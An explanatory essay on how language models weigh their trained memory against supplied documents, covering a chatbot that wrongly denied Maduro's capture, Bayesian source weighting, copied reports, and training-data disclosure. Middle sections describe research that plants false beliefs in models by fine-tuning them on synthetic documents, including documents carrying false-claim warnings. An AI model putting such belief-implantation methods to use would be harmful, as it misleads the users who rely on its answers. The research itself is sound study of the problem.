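# How language models weigh sources, and why instructions do not reliably override what they learned in training

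## Trained memory, supplied text and how much weight each deserves

A large language model is a program that writes by predicting, piece by piece, how a text continues. It can draw on two stores of information to answer a factual question. The first is its weights, the numbers that training adjusted while the program processed a very large body of text. What a model can state from its weights alone, with no document supplied, is its trained memory (research papers mostly call this "parametric knowledge"). The second is the context, which is everything in the prompt when the model answers, including instructions, the user's messages, documents and search results. The two stores often conflict, as do documents within the same prompt, and the answer then depends on how much the model relies on each. Companies that build products on these models have good reason to care about this reliance, but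 they can control it only indirectly.

On Saturday 3 January 2026, US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, and flew him out of the country (The Boston Globe, *Trump Venezuela updates*, 2026). Hours later, Brian Barrett, executive editor of WIRED, asked several chatbots about the raid. OpenAI's ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen" and blamed the user's confusion on sensational headlines and misinformation on social media. Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, also rejected the premise. Barrett asked the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus for an explanation. Marcus wrote in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that Anthropic's Claude and Google's chatbot did not make the mistake.

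The usual explanation is the knowledge cutoff, the date after which a model's training data contains little or nothing. The version of ChatGPT that WIRED used had a cutoff of September 2024, sixteen months before the raid, and WIRED called the wrong answers expected behaviour. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University objected to that in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). Its staff asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January and got the right answer, because this time the system searched the web. OpenAI can hardly have retrained the model in two days, so the system probably hadn't searched the first time. Marcus, who found the problem gone within a couple of hours, suspected that people at OpenAI had patched it by hand. The Tow Center's account seems better supported, but the companies do not disclose what triggers a search, and a manual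 fix to that trigger would be consistent with both accounts.

Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, means fetching documents and placing them in the context before the model answers. On 3 January that step apparently failed, and the model answered from memory. The model also claimed more than its memory could support, a fault that better search would only have hidden. Because its memory ended in September 2024, it was justified in saying only that it had no record of the event up to then, not that the event didn't happen.

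Unlike Barrett, some users pasted in screenshots of the news. Levante-EMV's *La IA falla con Venezuela* (2026), a Spanish newspaper report based on posts in AI forums, says ChatGPT dismissed those too, as fakes or rumours. This evidence is weaker than WIRED's, but the example is clearer because the screenshots contradicted what the model had learned in training.

Researchers call it a context–memory conflict when a supplied text contradicts what the model would answer from trained memory. News is an obvious source, and the survey *Conflicts in Texts* (2025) lists updated information as a prevalent cause. An earlier survey, *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs* (2024), also identified two other kinds of conflict, and *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) still uses the same division. One is the conflict between documents, where two texts in the same context contradict each other, as when a search returns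 last year's biography and this morning's report. Neither text has to be false. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) sorts these conflicts into six types, and only one is misinformation; the others come from inference, time, granularity, perspective and ambiguity.

The remaining kind of conflict is within memory, where a model gives different answers to similar questions. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) attributes this mainly to conflicting information in the training data. This is one reason to treat trained memory as a set of possible answers, each with a probability, which is also the form the arithmetic below requires.

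A chat system labels each message in the context with a role: "system" for standing instructions from the company that deploys the model, "user" for the person asking, and "tool" for what a search engine or calculator returns. Roles help determine whose instructions the model should follow, but not which statements are true, since a tool message may contain a good encyclopedia article or a spam page.

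### The odds formula

Bayes' rule, the standard account in probability theory of how evidence should change a degree of belief, gives the correct weight for a report:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio of report 1 × likelihood ratio of report 2 × …

The prior odds compare two answers before the model reads any documents, and here they come from trained memory. The posterior odds compare the same answers afterwards. A report's likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the report is if its claim is true than if the claim is false. If a question has only two possible answers and a source is right with probability r, the ratio is r/(1 − r), so a source that is right 80% of the time has a ratio of 0.8/0.2 = 4. Multiplying the ratios, as the formula does, is valid only if the reports are independent, meaning that an error in one does not make an error in another more likely,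 whichever answer is true.

Suppose that trained memory favours answer A over answer B at 9:1 and that every document in the context gives B.

| Documents that give B | Combined ratio | Odds A : B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 9 : 1 | A at 90% |
| One source, right 80% of the time | 4 | 9 : 4 | A at 69% |
| One source, right 95% of the time | 19 | 9 : 19 | B at 68% |
| Two independent sources, each right 80% of the time | 16 | 9 : 16 | B at 64% |
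| One 80% source and a verbatim copy of it | 4 | 9 : 4 | A at 69% |

A single source has to be right more than 90% of the time to overturn this memory. The order of the documents doesn't affect the result, because multiplication gives the same product in any order. But *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* reports experiments on seven actual models, which consistently tended to favour whichever evidence came earlier.

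When a question has more than two possible answers, the weight a source deserves also depends on how its errors are distributed. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) gives the general ratio, which is the source's odds of being right, r/(1 − r), divided by the share of its errors that fall on the answer it gave. If a source spreads its errors evenly over the three wrong options of a four-option question, the ratio is 3r/(1 − r), which *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) uses as the benchmark for multiple-choice tests. For a source that is right 80% of the time, this ratio is 12. If a source with the same accuracy makes all its errors by answering B, the ratio is only 4 when it answers B.

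The correction matters a great deal for surprising news, because a newspaper that gets one story in a hundred wrong will falsely announce a president's capture on far fewer than one day in a hundred. In this example, the capture of a sitting president by a foreign army has a prior probability of one in a thousand (an invented figure). If the newspaper would print that falsehood once in a hundred thousand days, and would almost certainly print the story if it were true, the likelihood ratio is about 100,000 and the report raises the probability to 99%. Using the newspaper's general accuracy of 99% instead gives a ratio of 99 and a probability of only about 9%, which would make the chatbot's scepticism look almost reasonable. A pasted screenshot is weaker evidence because anyone can fabricate one, and its ratio depends on how often users paste fakes.

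In the formula, the prior counts once and at full strength, which means it has an exponent of one. Kawada and Kellis tested whether this holds in practice. They measured the probability a model gave each answer before any evidence appeared, then proposed an answer through a user sentence or a tool result. On arithmetic problems, the exponent was between 0.20 and 0.65 in all nine models tested. With an exponent of 0.4, a 9:1 prior from memory counts as roughly 2.4:1, so a source that is 80% reliable, or 4:1, outweighs it when it should not. Arithmetic is a special case, and the exponent may well differ for news or biography.

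### Facts that may have changed

Trained memory records facts as of the cutoff, so a question about the present also depends on the chance that the fact has changed since. If memory gives A a 90% chance of having been right at the cutoff, the only possible change is from A to B, and the chance of that change is 30%, then A is right today with probability 0.9 × 0.7 = 63%. The prior odds fall from 9:1 to 1.7:1, and the same 80% source that failed to overturn the memory in the table now puts B at 70%. That source is enough to put B ahead whenever the chance of a change is above about 11%.

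The adjustment depends on the fact and on the time since the cutoff. It is practically nil for a country's highest mountain, but it grows month by month for the holder of an office. A careful reader would therefore defer to a new document most readily on facts that change often. Isabelle Augenstein's *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) describes an experiment in which her group at the University of Copenhagen found the reverse in language models. The group wrote questions about static facts, facts that change over time and facts that depend on viewpoint, and supplied contexts that contradicted what the models had learned. The models readily accepted the manipulated text on facts that never change, and resisted it more on facts that change regularly. How changeable a fact was predicted resistance more consistently than how well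 known it was.

### Copies and near-copies

The last row of the table shows the extreme case, a verbatim copy. It repeats whatever the first report says, right or wrong, so once we have that report, the copy is equally probable whether the claim is true or false. Its ratio is therefore 1, and even a hundred such copies add no evidence to the first report. Language models do not always discount such copies.

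Most real duplication is partial, as when two newspapers rewrite one agency dispatch and one of them makes an extra phone call. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) calculated exactly how much such reports should count in an artificial setting. A hidden fact is either true or false, and two sources each issue three reports on it, each with a 65% chance of being right. The researchers varied how strongly errors are correlated among reports from the same source, from 0 to 1, where the reports are pure copies. When a source's three reports agree, together they count as much as 3.0 independent reports at a correlation of 0, 1.70 at 0.3, 1.27 at 0.6 and 1.0 at 1. The corresponding likelihood ratios are about 6.4, 2.9, 2.2 and 1.9. Even a correlation of 0.3 therefore removes most of the value of the second and third reports, though some remains until the reports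 are pure copies.

For numerical estimates with normally distributed errors, k reports whose errors have correlation ρ are worth k/[1 + (k − 1)ρ] independent ones. Shao and colleagues take this formula from the older literature on combining experts. At a correlation of 0.5, ten reports are worth 1.8 independent ones, a thousand are worth just under 2, and adding more never raises the total above 2.

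"Count each source once", a common remedy for duplication, is therefore exact only for pure copies. Shao and colleagues tested the rule as an instruction, telling models to count each source's earliest report and ignore the rest. When the three reports shared a source label but erred independently, two strong models, which the paper lists as claude-opus-5-5 and gpt-6.1-sol, followed the rule in all 744 cases, and their probabilities moved away from the correct ones. The shift was almost exactly what the rule would cause in a reader who had been calculating correctly, so these models had apparently been combining the reports almost perfectly before they were given the instruction. However, the prompt gave them every number they needed, including the degree of dependence.

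The news from Caracas followed this pattern. Donald Trump announced the capture in a post, and US and Venezuelan confirmations followed (Republic World, 2026). Outlets that merely relayed the post, however many there were, would together count for little more than one report. The Venezuelan confirmation was much stronger evidence than another headline, because that government had no obvious interest in repeating a false American claim.

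### Why a fixed rule cannot supply the weights

"Always trust the document" is the simplest instruction a deployer can write. In the formula, it amounts to an infinite likelihood ratio, because r/(1 − r) grows without limit as r approaches 100%. The document then overrides any prior short of complete certainty, even when the model's memory is good and the document is poor. The rule also gives no answer when two documents disagree, since each has infinite weight against the other.

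What the rule costs depends on the model as much as on the source. A model that always adopts the supplied answer is right exactly as often as the source is. It gains from the source only on questions where the source is more reliable than the model would have been alone. A source that is right 80% of the time helps on questions where the model alone would manage 60%, and hurts on those where it would manage 95%. Kawada and Kellis extend this to models that defer only part of the time. Write G for the model's accuracy unaided, P⁺ for its accuracy after it sees a correct answer and P⁻ for its accuracy after it sees a wrong one. If correct answers help more than wrong ones do, consulting a source of reliability r pays when

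r > (G − P⁻) / (P⁺ − P⁻).

Full deference has P⁺ = 1 and P⁻ = 0, so the simple condition r > G applies again. Since G varies from question to question, a rule based only on the source will usually be wrong for some questions. Never trusting the document has the opposite defect, because it discards every correction.

A ranking of sources, such as official records above newspapers and newspapers above forums, can settle a disagreement between two sources when there is no strong prior on either side, but it doesn't determine how much evidence from lower sources should outweigh a higher one. Suppose a question has two possible answers and no prior preference between them, and the higher source is right 95% of the time and each lower source 80%. Two independent lower sources that agree (combined likelihood ratio 16) lose to the higher one (ratio 19), but three (ratio 64) beat it. If the higher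 source is right 99% of the time, it takes four. If the higher source is right 95% of the time and the lower ones 60%, it takes eight. The ranking is the same in all three cases. Reading it so strictly that no amount of lower evidence can outweigh a higher source again amounts to giving the higher source an infinite likelihood ratio.

Instructions that sound more quantitative can also fail to specify how much weight a source deserves. One prompt printed in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) tells the model to treat its task as Bayesian updating and to update "significantly" for highly reliable sources, "moderately" for moderately reliable ones and "minimally" for the less reliable. These adverbs rank the updates by size but don't set the sizes, so a model could follow the prompt exactly and end up at almost any probability.

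### What a deployer would need to know

To decide how much weight trained memory and each source deserve, a deployer would need to know how likely the model considers each answer before it reads the sources, how reliable each source is on that kind of question, and which sources copy each other.

The prior can be partly measured. Guo and colleagues estimated it by asking the same question up to 500 times without any hint and counting the answers. With open weights, one can read the probability of an answer directly, as Kawada and Kellis did. Both methods measure how readily a model produces A. A set of questions with known answers is also needed to estimate how often A is correct when the model produces it that readily. For anything after the training cutoff, the estimate must also account for the chance that the answer has changed.

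Statistical methods can estimate a source's reliability from the record of its past claims, but a model given that estimate may not apply it. Guo and colleagues told two small models that a predictor had a stated accuracy and then showed them the predictor's answer to a four-option question. Raising the stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should have multiplied the odds on the predicted answer by 361. On average, it multiplied them by about 4.3 in Qwen 3.5 2B and 1.5 in Gemma 4 E2B. Both models moved towards the predictor's answer even when its stated accuracy was 25%, which is chance. The large models in the copying experiment did near-perfect arithmetic. Model size probably explains part of the difference, but the tasks also differed, so the two results don't establish a clear trend.

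A text's reliability also depends on where it actually came from, but a model reads only the text. Kawada and Kellis distinguish between the origin a message claims, its role in the conversation, and the origin authenticated by a check outside the conversation. If a model gives extra weight to anything that looks like a calculator's output, anyone who can imitate that output can get the same weight for their own text.

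Copying is the hardest of the three to observe, because texts seldom list their sources. Engineers who combine readings from several sensors face the same difficulty. When they do not know how much the readings depend on one another, they use conservative rules that give up some information to avoid counting it twice. Language models have a further problem that sensors do not. The formula treats the prior and the documents as separate evidence, but a web page that agrees with trained memory may be one of the texts from which the model learned the claim. In that case, the agreement adds no evidence. To rule this out, a deployer would have to know what the training data contained.

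## How training stores claims and loses track of their sources

In the odds formula, a report gets weight according to how often its source is right. The procedure that gives a language model its trained memory has no term for this. Pretraining, the long first stage of training, goes through text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each position the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program compares this with the token that does come next and computes a penalty, called the loss:

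loss = −log p(next token | the tokens before it)

It then adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have made the loss smaller, and moves on.

Suppose a web page contains the sentence "The bridge opened in 1932", and the model gives "1932" a probability of 2% after the first four words. The loss, using natural logarithms, is 3.9. The adjustment raises the probability a little, and further pages with the same claim tend to raise it again. The steps shrink as the model learns, because the gradient on the correct token's score is proportional to 1 − p, which falls from 0.98 when the probability p is 2% to 0.1 when it is 90%.

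Suppose three pages give 1932 and six give 1934, and the preceding words don't help predict which year follows. The average loss is lowest when the model assigns a probability of one third to 1932 and two thirds to 1934, matching their shares of the pages. The six pages may all derive from one misprint in a tourist brochure. In the odds formula they would then count as about one report, but in training each counts in full unless the developer removed the duplicates beforehand. This is a form of repetition bias that arises before anyone writes a prompt.

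A source can affect the model's prediction if the text names it. If "According to the Herald" always precedes 1934, the model lowers its loss by learning the date the Herald reported. Learning that the Herald is wrong doesn't lower the loss unless it helps the model predict some other text. A user who later asks when the bridge opened will probably not mention a newspaper, so the model answers from what its weights store for the question alone. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) say that models give unreliable citations for what they know because standard pretraining neglects attribution.

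Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models from scratch on biographies of invented people and measured how much factual information the weights held. The models stored about 2 bits per weight when each fact appeared 1,000 times during training, and about 1 bit when each appeared 100 times. Varied wording also mattered. Models that always saw a person's details in the same sentences and the same order could reproduce the text but could answer almost no questions about it. A rumour that many sites retell in their own words therefore probably affects what a model learns more than one they copy verbatim, and is harder for a developer to filter out.

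How often a name appears in training data can even decide a model's answer to a question where frequency is irrelevant. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked models at successive points in training which of two countries was larger. Early on, their small models (163 million weights) tended to name the country they had seen more often, such as France rather than Brazil, although Brazil is larger. The models learned to compare areas only if the training data contained enough worked comparisons, and a preference for the more frequent name never quite disappeared. The same phases appeared in the OLMo-2 models, which have up to 32 billion weights and learned from natural text, although a phase was missing for some tasks and model sizes.

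### Training on documents that deny their own claims

The texts discussed so far asserted their claims. In May 2026, Harry Mayne, Lev McKinney and colleagues published experiments with documents that explicitly denied the claims they described, and called the result Negation Neglect.

They used a version of synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further on articles, textbook passages and similar documents that another model has written as if some invented fact were true. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, had shown how deeply such documents can affect a model. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 documents about one false fact, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages. A model that had learned that cakes bake at 450 °F (the usual figure is 350 °F) would use the false temperature when it wrote software for an oven. The researchers also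 told the models "You were just finetuned on something false" and asked them to answer from common sense and first principles. This lowered the rate of false answers only slightly, although facts that contradicted basic science, such as an inverse cube law of gravity, were easier to dislodge. When the same group put false facts in the prompt instead, the models used them readily but often abandoned them when challenged.

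Mayne's team began with that work's observation that a disclaimer at the top of the documents had not prevented the belief. They invented six claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics and that Queen Elizabeth II wrote a graduate-level textbook on the programming language Python. For each claim, they generated varied documents that treated it as true, then added several sentences before and after the text warning that the content was false and nobody should believe it. They trained a separate copy of the model Qwen3.5-397B on the documents for each claim.

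The researchers measured belief by asking each model 50 questions of four types, including some that pressed it on its answer, and counting the answers that treated the claim as true. "Belief" here refers only to this count.

| What the model had read | Belief rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the claim | 2.5% |
| Plain documents, in training | 92.4% |
| Documents with warnings, in training | 88.6% |
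| Documents with warnings, in the context only | 15.3% |
| Documents that also gave the true facts, in training | 39.9% |
| Documents with the denial inside the claim, in training | 0% and 7% (two claims) |

The warnings lowered the belief rate by less than four percentage points. The rate was similar even when a reminder that the claim was false came immediately before and after every sentence that mentioned it. The effect appeared in every model the team tested, including Kimi K2.5 and GPT-4.1.

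The model mostly rejected the claims when the same flagged documents were in its context, so it can use the warnings there. But training fails to transfer the warning into the weights along with the claim.

Corrections helped more than warnings. When the documents also stated who had really won the race (Noah Lyles), the belief rate fell to 39.9%, and the model was more likely to keep believing the more plausible claims. Putting the denial in the same sentence as the claim almost completely prevented the false belief. A model trained on documents that said Sheeran "did not win" the race learned that he did not win it.

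The team also tried four other kinds of label on a smaller model, Qwen3.5-35B. One called the claim fiction, and another gave it a 3% probability of being true. A reader who believed the second label would end up close to 3%. The model's belief in the claim rose from 12.0% to above 97% with every kind of label, whether the label appeared only around the document or also around each sentence about the claim. Similarly, Qwen3-30B learned to misbehave from transcripts of bad behaviour that opened with a warning never to respond in that way, though some other models did not.

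### Two ways to fit the same documents

Mayne's team then asked whether a model could learn to predict the flagged documents and still deny the claim. They trained Qwen3.5-35B on documents about an invented eruption of Vesuvius in 2015, with reminders throughout that it never happened, and added 150 questions whose sample answers denied the eruption or didn't mention it. The trained model denied the eruption in conversation, and its loss on similar documents it had not seen fell from 2.00 to 1.12, the same drop as in training without the extra questions.

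Two sets of weights predicted the documents equally well, one that made the model deny the eruption and one that made it assert that the eruption happened. The training objective scores only predictions, so it does not favor either set. When the researchers removed the questions and continued training on the documents, the belief rate climbed quickly. They conclude that training has an inductive bias towards the weights that produce belief, meaning that it tends to reach them even though other weights fit equally well. They do not establish where the bias comes from.

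The wording of the documents may partly explain this. A document that warns against the Sheeran story still contains the sentence in which Sheeran wins gold, and training raises the probability of each word in that sentence. If the sentence is instead negated, the claim that he won never appears as a string of words. One other result fits this account. The 7% in the table comes from training on documents stating that an invented man, Brennan Holloway, is not a dentist. The model produced denials that he was a dentist in open conversation, but still produced "dentist" when asked to fill in a blank. When the team stopped training on the words related to dentistry, the rate fell to 1.6%.

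Several objections came up in the discussion that followed. If training ignores labels, why do models know that Harry Potter is fictional? The researchers replied that a great many other documents describe Harry Potter as a book or a film, so that the knowledge need not come from labels on the novels. They also recalled a run that mixed plain documents half and half with documents that denied the claim within the sentence. For the more outlandish claims, belief ended near zero. One of their own experiments even went the other way. After training on an invented earthquake that destroyed San Francisco in 2023, Kimi K2.5 would often bring up the disaster and then dismiss it as the plot of the film *San Andreas*. Here the model had a fictional setting ready to which it could assign the claim, and a bare warning doesn't supply one. (The experimenter later suspected that the training had been too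 gentle, which would also weaken the belief.)

Another objection is that the experiment's training differed from pretraining. The team used low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of additional ones, and it used many documents about a single claim. Pretraining changes all the weights and mixes documents about each subject with documents about millions of others. A model that encounters the false story only occasionally, between true reports of the same race, may be more likely to learn to distinguish the two. The result held when the researchers varied the number of additional weights, up to the maximum their training service allowed. They agreed that training all the weights, at rates closer to those of pretraining, would be worth trying. Until someone tries it, the 88.6% figure describes narrow fine-tuning and cannot be assumed to hold for every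 flagged falsehood on the web.

"The following is false: Sheeran won" and "Sheeran did not win" had very different effects, though both deny the same thing. Some readers defended the models by arguing that people rarely deny things nobody believes, so many denials of a claim are some evidence for it. This could justify a small increase in belief, but it cannot explain why the two phrasings had such different effects.

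Retracted scientific papers would be a natural test, because publishers often leave the text up and add a notice at the top. In rough early checks, the team found cases where a model gave a retracted paper's conclusions when asked about the subject, but correctly reported the retraction when asked about the paper. This looks like Negation Neglect, but the model may also have been trained on a copy from before the retraction, and nobody has distinguished between the two explanations.

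### Experiments in which training did register the source

An earlier experiment, reported in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023), found that a model can learn to treat sources differently. The researchers replaced the names of 4,000 famous people with random aliases and fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, a model with 2.8 billion weights, on two kinds of text. Definitions stated who an alias stood for, for instance that "xyz" is Cleopatra. Separate questions and answers gave facts about the alias, such as that xyz was a queen. Each definition began with one of two meaningless six-character tags. Definitions with one tag always agreed with the questions and answers, and definitions with the other never did.

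In a second stage, the model saw definitions of new aliases under both tags, with no questions and answers to confirm or refute them. It then answered questions about the new aliases more accurately when their definitions carried the tag that had been reliable in the first stage. The model could only have learned which tag was more reliable from that first stage. The researchers call this implicit meta-learning, because ordinary training had changed how the model learned from later text. The difference in accuracy was small but consistent over 20 repetitions with fresh tags and aliases. It became noticeable in models with about 1 billion weights and grew with model size.

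In one variation, a tag's definitions were right only half the time, and the tags made no difference. In another, the tags were right 95% of the time, and a false definition with the reliable tag influenced the model more than a true one with the unreliable tag, even though the model had also trained on answers that contradicted the false one. A tag's track record could therefore outweigh direct evidence about a particular case. But the model did not treat reliability consistently, because when asked directly for the name behind an alias, it did better on definitions with a third tag that it had never seen before than on those with the reliable tag. The researchers could not explain why.

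The team's tentative explanation is that, after the first stage, the weight changes for learning a reliable-looking definition align more closely with those that would improve answers about the same alias. Learning the definition therefore improves those answers more. The team measured this alignment directly but could not establish what causes it.

They also tested whether the model retains a definition's source after training. They trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity as it answered a question, to predict which tag the alias's definition had carried. With the standard word order (tag, alias, name), the classifier failed. The tag had apparently affected how strongly the model absorbed the definition, without leaving a trace the classifier could find. The classifier succeeded when the alias came before the tag, so this loss depends on word order.

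Allen-Zhu and Li studied a different benefit of labels, the amount a model can store. They filled seven eighths of the training text with "junk", biographies of so many invented people that each appeared less than once on average. The remaining eighth described people whose facts appeared 100 times each. The junk cut the storage of these repeated facts by a factor of up to 20. Putting a special token in front of every non-junk biography reduced the loss to a factor of 2, even though nobody told the model what the token meant. The researchers compare the token to a domain name such as wikipedia.org and describe the text it marks as high-quality. In the experiment, however, the marked biographies were no truer than the junk, and their facts were only repeated more often. The token would presumably help a model store falsehoods that a site kept repeating just as much.

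Real web addresses also help at a larger scale. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 8 billion weights with the website's name before each document. They left the name out for the last 10% of pretraining so that the models would also work without it. At 1.6 billion weights and 160 billion tokens of text, the average score on ten benchmarks rose from 55.7 to 56.7, which a standard model reached only with 240 billion tokens. Replacing each site's name with a random string gave the same 56.7, so the improvement didn't depend on recognising the names, only on marking which documents belonged together. Gao and colleagues consider two explanations possible. The model may learn from the documents' content which groups deserve more attention, or the grouping may merely help it organise the text. Their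 benchmarks don't test whether the model would treat a claim as less likely to be true because it came from a poor site.

Khalifa and colleagues tried to train a model to name the training document behind its answer. They gave each of 100,000 synthetic documents an identifier, continued pretraining TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, on them, and then taught it to cite identifiers for half of the documents. On the other half, it named the right document for 47.3% of its correct answers when the identifier had followed every sentence in training, which nearly doubled the amount of text. An identifier that appeared only once, at the beginning or the end, worked poorly unless the model also learned to recite the rest of the document before citing it. The test measured whether the model remembered where a fact came from. It did not measure whether the model could judge a document's reliability,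 and because each fact appeared in only one document, the model never had to deal with conflicting sources.

### What could reconcile the results

These experiments conflict less than their titles suggest. Krasheninnikov's model still absorbed definitions under the bad tag, only somewhat less than the others. In Mayne's experiment, the flagged documents also produced slightly less belief than the plain ones, 88.6% against 92.4%. A model may discount a source slightly and still believe most of its claims. Researchers will then see success if they test for any difference between sources, but failure if they measure the final level of belief.

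The labels also differed in whether they helped predict other text. In Krasheninnikov and colleagues' first stage, a definition under the good tag helped with the questions and one under the bad tag did not, so attending to the tag lowered the loss. In the Negation Neglect documents, the warning predicted little except more warnings, and no other training text depended on the claim being false. The corrections came closest to providing such text, and they did reduce belief. Mayne's team similarly suspects that models have seen too few documents of this kind to learn what the labels imply. If so, pretraining on many flagged falsehoods, together with other documents that treat the same claims as false, should teach the model to heed the flag. A small trial of this idea gave mixed to negative results, and nobody has reported a large one.

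Where the claim appears in the training example may also matter. In a short unpublished check, Mayne's team put a paragraph describing the claim into the user's message, excluded that paragraph from the loss, and trained on the full documents as before. The model did not come to believe the claim at all. A natural explanation is that it could predict the documents from the paragraph, so training did not have to store the claim in the weights.

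Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, used a similar arrangement for the opposite purpose, to make a single model accept any fact placed in a special block of its prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about roughly 10,000 invented facts, each document preceded by its fact in that block, with the block again excluded from the loss. On simple questions about facts absent from training, the share of answers that adopted the stated fact without citing the prompt rose from 9% to 86%. The model also kept most of its ability to tell real people and places from invented ones. Models trained on documents about one false fact without the block lost that ability. This supports the idea that the weights change less when the context already accounts for the text. It doesn't show that a label such as "unreliable source" would have the same effect,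 because the block, unlike a label, contained the claim itself.

All the evidence that a model can learn to weigh sources by their accuracy comes from experiments with the artificial tags, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues list the toy data as a limitation. Web text is harder because a real newspaper is right about some subjects and wrong about others, and its claims reach the model through pages that don't name it. Even a model that had discounted a poor source during training might be unable to identify later which of its beliefs came from that source. To follow an instruction to disregard what it learned from forums, for example, the model would need a record of which facts came from them, and standard training does not reward the model for keeping one.

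## What is unknown about a deployed model's training data

A model has no usable record of which source it learned a claim from, but its developer could keep one. The developer chose the crawls, filters and licensed archives, and could in principle count, for example, how many pages date a bridge to 1932 and how many date it to 1934. A company that deploys the model knows only what the developer publishes about the training data.

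### What developers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the most systematic survey of such disclosures, scored 13 AI companies on 100 indicators. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Training data was among the subjects the companies disclosed least about. The average score was 41, down from 58 in the previous year's index. Part of the fall may be due to rewritten indicators and newly added companies, but most companies included in both years also scored lower.

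Twenty of the indicators concern data, such as the five largest sources of each kind, the total size, and the mix of languages. A company could satisfy most of them without revealing whether the model had seen a particular page. The two that come closest to revealing this are whether a third party has direct access to the data and whether an outsider could rebuild the dataset from its description.

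The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the training content, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026. Providers fill in a form from the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the summary is meant to provide transparency and help parties such as copyright holders exercise their rights. That is probably why the form requires providers to report where the data came from but very little about what the texts claim.

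OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives the amount of text as "more than 10 trillion tokens", the highest of three bands. It names one public dataset, Common Crawl, a regularly updated archive of web pages, but doesn't specify which releases OpenAI used. The form asks for the most relevant domain names crawled, but OpenAI lists categories such as "legal and government resources". OpenAI's own crawler collected pages from about March 2013 to May 2026, and "some data" dates from no later than 6 August 2026.

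This is fairly typical of the large developers. By early December 2026, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a scorecard from researchers at Trinity College Dublin, listed 80 summaries and another 46 models that seemed to need one but had none. The lab gave GPT-6 Astra a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. The best grades went to smaller projects such as Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), the lab complained that most providers who use Common Crawl omit the version and that none had named the websites they crawl. The lab is campaigning for fuller summaries, but anyone can check these two omissions in the published forms.

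California's law AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires a "high-level summary" of training datasets that addresses twelve topics (Chambers and Partners, *Trade Secrets 2026*, 2026). Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law, arguing that training datasets are trade secrets, "valuable precisely because they are not public" (Bloomberg Government, *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025). In March 2026, a federal judge declined to suspend the law during the case (PPC Land, *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, 2026). xAI appealed, and CAIDP expected a decision before the end of the year (*Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*).

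Developers withhold their training data partly because of competition, and probably also because of the risk of lawsuits. Anthropic settled one copyright case over its training data for $1.5 billion, and a list of crawled websites would help future plaintiffs.

Suppose a deployer wants to know why a model gives 1934 for the bridge. The deployer cannot tell from OpenAI's summary whether the training data included the brochure with the misprint. If the summary named the Common Crawl releases, the deployer could look up every page about the bridge but would still not know which ones were kept after filtering. The summary mentions deduplication without describing the method, and a method that removes only identical pages would leave all six retellings of the misprint. The publisher may have corrected the page since the crawl, so the model may have learned from a version that is no longer online.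 The deployer also could not tell whether the date came from a commercial partner's archive, because OpenAI does not name the partners.

### Asking the model, counting readers and searching open text

Without a record of the training data, the easiest substitute is to ask the model a question without giving it a document and see what it answers. This measures what the model can produce under one set of instructions, which may be a poor guide to what it learned in training.

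*FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on four-option questions about financial facts from January to September 2026. Forced to choose, GPT-6 Astra was right 53.8% of the time, about as often as a model that knew 38% of the answers and guessed the rest at random. When it could also answer "IDK" (I don't know), Astra did so on 96.4% of questions and answered 3.5% correctly, so almost all the answers it gave were right. GPT-5.6 Terra abstained less often, on 63.7% of questions, but only about half of the answers it gave were right. A model's refusal or confident answer therefore doesn't establish whether it saw the fact in training.

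Researchers also use a Wikipedia article's page views as a rough measure of how much text about its subject was in a model's training data. Page views can mislead because they count how often people read an article, not how much people have written about the subject. A celebrity's death may bring millions of readers to an article that hardly changes, while a species of beetle may appear on thousands of database pages that almost nobody opens. Views after the training cutoff are also irrelevant. Even a perfect measure of how much text about the bridge was in the training data would not show how many pages gave 1932 and how many gave 1934.

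A few developers publish their training data, as the Allen Institute for AI does for its Olmo models, so researchers can search for a claim in the documents those models learned from. But a search for an exact phrase misses paraphrases, which may teach a model more than verbatim copies do. It also counts pages that quote the claim in order to deny it, unless someone reads the results.

An open corpus is only an imperfect substitute for a closed model's training data. It may contain much of the same public web text, but the closed model's developer will have filtered that text differently and added private material. For Astra, the private material includes partner archives, conversations with users of OpenAI's products, and text written by other models. Failing to find a claim in an open corpus is therefore weak evidence that a closed model never saw it.

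### Measuring the effective cutoff

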